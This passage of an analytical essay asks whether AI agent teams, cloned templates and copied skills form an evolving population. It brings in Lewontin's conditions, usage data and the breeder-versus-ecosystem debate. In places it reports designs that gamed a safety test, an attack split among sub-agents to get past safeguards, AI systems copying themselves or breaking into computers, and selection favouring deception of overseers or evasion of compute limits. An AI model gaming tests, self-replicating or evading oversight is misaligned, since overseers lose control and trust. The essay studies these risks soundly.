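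Users who switch to a colleague's model or prompt judge it mainly by what it does for its owner. Harm to other people's agents would slow its spread only if the harm came back to the user. In the collective risk game with groups of 64, GPT's Selfish setup reached 80 per cent of users while group payoff was 23 per cent. Willis and colleagues caution that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, and present the results as signs of risk rather than predictions.

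A firm that clones a successful team template copies a collective if it copies the roles and rules along with the agents. This could favour an agent that looks unproductive by itself, such as a checker that writes no code but catches the other agents' errors. Cloning should also favour teams that still work in a new setting. If a team succeeded because of one customer's files, its copies may do poorly elsewhere.

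Cloning can also spread designs that exploit a flaw in the firm's scoring. In one run of AgentBreeder, the design with the best safety score reached 95.2 per cent, while none of the original designs exceeded 41. A firm that looked only at safety would have cloned that design, but its helpfulness score was only 49.6 per cent, compared with at least 85 for the originals. Rosser and Foerster concluded that such designs had exploited the safety test, and they excluded them when picking the best overall.

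Retiring a team only removes a collective. The effect on later teams depends on how the firm uses the money it saves. If it clones a better team, that team gains an offspring. If it copies good agents into existing teams, only members reproduce. If it writes a new team from scratch, the surviving teams may gain no offspring. The firm might also move the retired team's agents elsewhere, so that they outlive their team, as many members of defeated New Guinea clans did.

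### Good agents in poor teams

Switching and cloning can favour different agents if the ones that do best alone do not make the best teams. The tests in *EvoMAS* offer some evidence on this. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of two models solved alone and in three kinds of team. MetaGPT and ChatDev are software teams designed by people.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
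|---|---|---|
| Alone | 33.6% | 56.4% |
| In MetaGPT | 40.9% | 43.8% |
| In ChatDev | 26.1% | 36.2% |
| In teams evolved by EvoMAS | 42.7% | 60.4% |

Qwen's lead over Claude was 22.8 points when each worked alone but only 2.9 points in MetaGPT, whose organisation raised Claude's score and lowered Qwen's. Evolved teams that could mix models scored higher still, at 63.8 per cent, so filling every role with the strongest single model was not the best choice.

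The observed results in the table support only a weak form of the inference that firms would build poor teams by choosing agents on individual scores, because the model that did better alone also did better in every team. But individual scores were a poor guide to how large its advantage would be and to whether a team would help at all.

Safety may be just as hard to predict from tests of single agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safe behaviour in individual agents often fails to carry over to groups. In one of its examples, a hacking group got around safeguards by dividing an attack among several sub-agents.

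*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses the Price equation to separate selection between groups from selection within them in firms that use AI agents. The between-group part would be positive whether a firm cloned its best team or just added agents to it. To tell which kind of selection was at work, the firm would need a record of which team each new team came from, in addition to its performance figures.

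## Are there enough competing, reproducing AI teams to form a population?

A firm could count its own lineages of AI teams if it recorded which team each new team came from. No such public record appears to exist for AI teams in general, so estimating how many compete and reproduce requires combining evidence from registries, public code and companies' own reports.

### What to count

Anyone counting the teams has to establish that they are distinct, that they compete for the same resource, that some leave offspring teams, and that the offspring inherit their parents' differences. Teams are distinct if an operator can change one without changing the others. Competition determines which teams belong in the same count, though it is not one of Lewontin's conditions. For example, a team that answers a bank's emails and a team that designs chips for another company may both leave many copies without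 taking work or money from each other.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents in 2,000 teams of five. In 1,900 of those teams, the agents read their roles and rules from one shared file, so the 1,900 count as a single team that has grown. That leaves 101 distinct teams. Forty of them compete for the same computing budget, and 12 of those 40 have produced offspring teams. The other 28 still count because they are competitors. Under these conditions, the company has a population of 40 teams, provided that offspring teams resemble their parents.

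Counts of agents can also overstate how many agents there are. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that 49.5 per cent of registrations were empty placeholders and that another 47.0 per cent came from templates and showed little activity after registration. Only 0.9 per cent were genuine agents.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes a stricter count that includes only active AI systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model. Copying a model's files or restarting a system adds to the count only if it results in another active system that can help to add more. This rule excludes from the population a sub-agent that does one job and stops, as well as a saved team template that nobody runs.

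### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. They proved that, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours from the first launch.

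The group might count as one collective, because its agents worked on a shared problem and could communicate within the group. All the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent a total of 2.7 million messages. But the group might not count as a collective at all, because OpenAI describes no roles or rules that belonged to it, and without them 10,000 copies of one model are more like a crowd than a team.

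OpenAI's other groups come closer to being a population. They differed in size, and OpenAI gave them different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others trying to prove that they can break down. OpenAI also shifted computing power in response to success, moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

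But that success benefited a problem rather than a group, and OpenAI doesn't mention copying any group. It also mixed the groups' ideas partway through, using its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful findings from every group. It then wrote new prompts from those findings, including prompts for the group that found the proof. The ideas behind the proof may therefore have come from many groups, as founders do in a migrant pool.

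Lo and Zhao cite the run as an example of agents that can fail together because they share a model and computing infrastructure.

### Teams in public records

I found no figure for the number of AI teams in use, or for the share of deployed systems that use several agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 worked on deployed agents. A sample of 86 could estimate a share to within about 11 percentage points, but it could not give the total number of teams.

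Software for building teams is easier to count than the teams themselves. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (April 2026) examined 70 agent projects and found that 21 supported only a single agent, 13 had a coordinator that manages specialised workers, and nine let agents start further agents at several levels. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (July 2026) followed 15 leading frameworks for building agent systems and does not claim to cover them all. Even a complete count of frameworks would not show how many teams exist, because one framework could have been used to build thousands of teams or hardly any.

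How often agents form teams depends heavily on the model. *SWE Atlas* (May 2026) tested agents on questions about large codebases. Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one sub-agent in 96.5 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 1.1 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3 per cent, although they too had a tool for delegating work. The questions were well suited to delegation, so the Claude figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. Each team also existed for only one trial, so it had no time to found another.

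Agents that work in the same place are not necessarily a team. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (June 2026) examined 116,211 public code repositories, which are shared folders for software projects. Two or more of five well-known coding agents had proposed changes in 1.7 per cent of them, or about 2,000. Among 2,807 more popular repositories, the share was 8.3 per cent. But only two cases of one agent acting on another's work were directly observable. That count is a lower bound, since agents can affect each other without leaving a visible trace.

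Files that define several agents for one project are the nearest thing to public team templates. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (February 2026) found 450 sub-agents defined in 131 repositories. The median repository defined two and the largest defined 17. None of the repositories stored the memory files that such agents can keep, so anyone who copied the definitions would get a team's instructions but not its memory. There seems to be no count of how often people copy such sets.

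Many more projects have a file of written instructions for any agent that works on them. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier estimates that range from 5 per cent of mature repositories to 21.7 per cent of repositories that use agents. An offspring team could inherit such a file, but a single agent may equally use it.

### Copying skills

The best data on copying are about skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. It is only part of an agent, so these data describe a level below the member. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted more than two million listings on one marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier.

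In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated history of public files on GitHub to work out who copied skills from whom. The data cover the first ten months of the skill file format, from October 2025, and include 2,193,119 cases of one repository acquiring one skill. Half of all skill files on GitHub are exact copies of another file. A skill with web design guidelines reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying.

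The copies behave like separate individuals. Only 20.9 per cent of them followed a later edit to their source, so a copy can keep its own differences and pass them on. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute links to numbered versions instead of copies, so that security fixes can reach users. That change would also make the spread of a skill more like one individual growing than many individuals reproducing.

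Copying is also highly concentrated. Most adoptions led to no further copies, and almost all copies came from a few repositories. Seddik reports a concentration statistic, *k*, of 0.086, where lower values mean greater concentration. If each adoption led to one more copy on average, this would imply that about 80 per cent led to none and that the variance was about 12.6. Chance would then affect 1,000 adoptions as strongly as it ordinarily affects about 80, unless the successful skills spread because they were better.

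There is some evidence that a skill's content affects how widely it spreads. Skills that Seddik flagged as risky, for example because they tell an agent to take dangerous actions, reached 28.6 per cent of repositories, compared with 41.1 per cent expected by chance. But people mostly copied whole catalogues of skills, so a poor skill could spread by being in a popular catalogue. The number of stars users gave a repository hardly predicted how often others copied from it.

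Catalogues resemble reproducing collectives more than anything else in these data, because people copy them as units. They are not teams, though, since the skills in a catalogue need not work together. Their exact parentage is also uncertain. In 1,534 folders, the software that installed a skill had recorded its source. That source had held the skill earlier in 99.1 per cent of cases, but Seddik's method identified it in only 26.7 per cent, usually attributing the skill to a large catalogue instead. The data therefore show when and how unevenly skills spread more reliably than they show where the skills were copied from.

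### From agents to reproducing teams

The table starts with all agents and narrows to teams that meet every condition. The dates are publication dates, and an empty cell means that no figure was found.

| What is counted | Best figure | Date and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All AI agents in use | | |
| Genuine agents among registered ones | 0.9% | June 2026, registrations under ERC-8004 |
| Repositories with work by several coding agents | 1.7%, or about 2,000 | June 2026, 116,211 public repositories |
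| Repositories that define sub-agents | 131 | February 2026, public repositories in one study |
| Distinct teams in use, with their own roles and rules | | |
| Distinct teams that compete for the same resource | | |
| Competing teams that have left offspring teams | | |
| Competing teams in populations that meet all four conditions | | |

The figures come from different samples, so dividing one by another would not give a valid estimate of the share of agents in reproducing teams. The lower rows are empty for teams in ordinary use. The numbers for teams inside search programs are known but small; EvoMAS, for example, never had more than 34 team designs.

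### Breeders and ecosystems

Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems evolve by natural selection in any important sense. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes a *breeder* setting, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* setting, where selection arises from an open environment and people lose control.

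The classic digital ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there although nobody selected for them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that AI development is moving toward ecosystems like this, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that people choose the coding tests that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring, so the process is breeding. Boudry published a shorter version as a journal commentary in July 2026.

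Both sides accept that breeding can meet Lewontin's conditions. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it. A flock of sheep is a population even though a farmer decides which sheep breed. AI teams that operators copy could also form a population, and the dispute is mainly about what that population would become.

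The part of the dispute most relevant to teams is about templates. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that where anyone can easily copy and modify an agent template, many users and competitors shape what spreads, and they think this is more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that when people have different aims, one selfish type is less likely to win everywhere. If Boudry is right about the variety of aims, that variety also divides teams into smaller sets of competitors, and chance plays a larger role within each set.

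Selection by a breeder can still produce traits the breeder did not want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, people wrote the payment rules, yet accuracy collapsed in a market that charged only for length. This supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's worry about side effects, but it is not evidence that selection had escaped human control, since the experimenters could have changed the rule or stopped the run.

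According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, unless control is perfect, any attempt to control reproduction will most strongly favour traits that evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For example, if a firm closes teams that exceed a computing limit but doesn't count the computing their sub-agents use, teams that hand most of their work to sub-agents would survive more often.

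### The reply and Boudry's answer

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that breeding can also go wrong. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The paper also cites AI systems that have copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others that broke into computers to make copies. It does not attribute these abilities to evolution, but suggests that they could allow a change from breeding to an ecosystem. Given the stakes, Müller and colleagues want regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

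Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that farmers bred dogs and crops by their visible traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. Boudry also thinks that appeals to precaution can do harm by ignoring a technology's benefits, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents because uncontrolled evolution over many generations could be dangerous. The remaining disagreement is largely about how near that danger is. Some systems have copied themselves, which is a reason not to treat the ecosystem setting as remote, but these examples do not show that copies vary, compete and leave more copies over many generations.

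A single system that copies itself is also not a team that reproduces. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's description of AI systems that assemble dozens of models for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity". The short-lived sub-agents in *SWE Atlas* fit that description. But the files that define a team can outlast every run, so a lineage could pass through them even if no agent ran for more than a few minutes. Drexler's point therefore counts more strongly against lineages of running teams than against lineages of team designs.

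### AI systems that design their successors

Some arrangements are hard to place in either setting because AI designs the variants and people choose among them. Harris (2026) models this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, where each program proposes its descendants and people decide how much computing power those descendants receive.

Early success does not reliably predict long-run success in this model. Suppose one design has three direct descendants, but every later program in its line has only one. Another design has two direct descendants, and so does every later program in its line. After five generations, the first line has three programs and the second has 32. Harris calls the measure of long-run success a *lineage exponent*.

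Harris proves that fitness need not rise over time, because a program may design worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a successor that goes on copying itself exactly, fitness settles at the highest level the programs can reach. If deceiving the people who allocate computing power adds to fitness, selection favours deception along with ability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, although a flawed test could still reward the wrong trait.

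The supervisor in Evolving Agent Teams already designs successor teams, as in Harris's model, but each team has only one successor, so the model's competition is missing. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems. It could represent a whole team as one program, but not how the agents inside the team affect its success.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators need something they can test. They propose checking each system for five properties, each of which could apply to a team:

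| Property | What to check in a team |
|---|---|
| It can create new instances by itself | Can it start another whole team, or only sub-agents? |
| Changes persist and pass to later versions | Do new teams keep the roles, rules and memory? |
| Something produces variation | Can agents rewrite the way the team is organised? |
| Something selects among variants | Does a better team last longer or leave more teams? |
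| It can act on its environment | Can it obtain accounts, computing power or customers? |

Rana and Singh write about AI systems in general, but the right-hand column applies their list to teams. This matters because agents could have all five properties while their teams had none, for instance if the agents copied and rewrote themselves but joined a new team for every task.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and deployment settings. Those records would provide much of the information missing from a census of teams, especially if they also identified each team's parent team. The proposed limits on release include bans on a system deploying itself without supervision or acquiring its own cloud computing, and tests that it can be shut down. These safeguards are useful, but most are rules about what a system may do, and none specifies the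 number of competing teams, rate of copying or degree of inheritance at which a population would become worrying.

### Persistence without descent

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes by which people and AI might together become a new kind of evolving individual. On the first, which Rainey calls "persistence without descent", AI systems do not reproduce, but they last, improve through retraining, and change the conditions in which people live. On the second, AI systems form their own reproducing lineages and enter partnerships with people. On the third, children receive AI systems derived from their parents' systems, so the combination of person and AI passes down a family.

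Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit the description of systems that persist without reproducing. OpenAI's mathematical agents are a small-scale example, since the company switched running agents to a newer version of their model. Such an update changes every team that uses the model but adds no teams.

Rainey's example of a business is closer to AI teams. Businesses differ and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. If a business's routines, knowledge and methods of making decisions were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people. The new business might then resemble its parent closely enough for competition to select among such businesses. Rainey presents this as a possibility and gives no example of it happening. For an AI team, the roles, rules and shared memory would have to be portable.

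### Is there a population now?

The strongest evidence for a population of AI collectives comes from search programs in which whole team designs compete and reproduce. These populations are real but small, and people set their rules and decide when they end. Outside these programs, people copy skills on a large scale, the copies change separately, and some lineages last many generations. This makes an evolving population of skills plausible, and it means the habits and tools for copying whole teams already exist.

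The evidence against a wider population of teams is mostly the lack of lineages. The teams in the *SWE Atlas* test formed for one trial, the saved sets of sub-agents in public code are few and small, and OpenAI pooled its groups' findings instead of copying the groups. This doesn't rule out lineages inside companies, whose records are private. But current evidence gives no good reason to believe that teams in ordinary use form a population that meets all four conditions.

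Seddik's method could test this for public team designs. Researchers would trace the files that define a project's agents and check whether people copy them as a set. Suppose a project has a planner, a coder and a checker, and each file has a 10 per cent chance of reaching any given repository. If people copied the files independently, all three would appear together in about one repository in 1,000. If they appeared together in one in 20, people would almost certainly be copying the whole set, and researchers could begin to count its offspring.

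They would then need to measure how heritable the designs' performance is and whether the better designs leave more copies. Companies could do the same with their private teams if they logged each team's parent, its computing budget and the date it closed. A few dozen competing designs could be enough if some had an advantage of 5 per cent or more.
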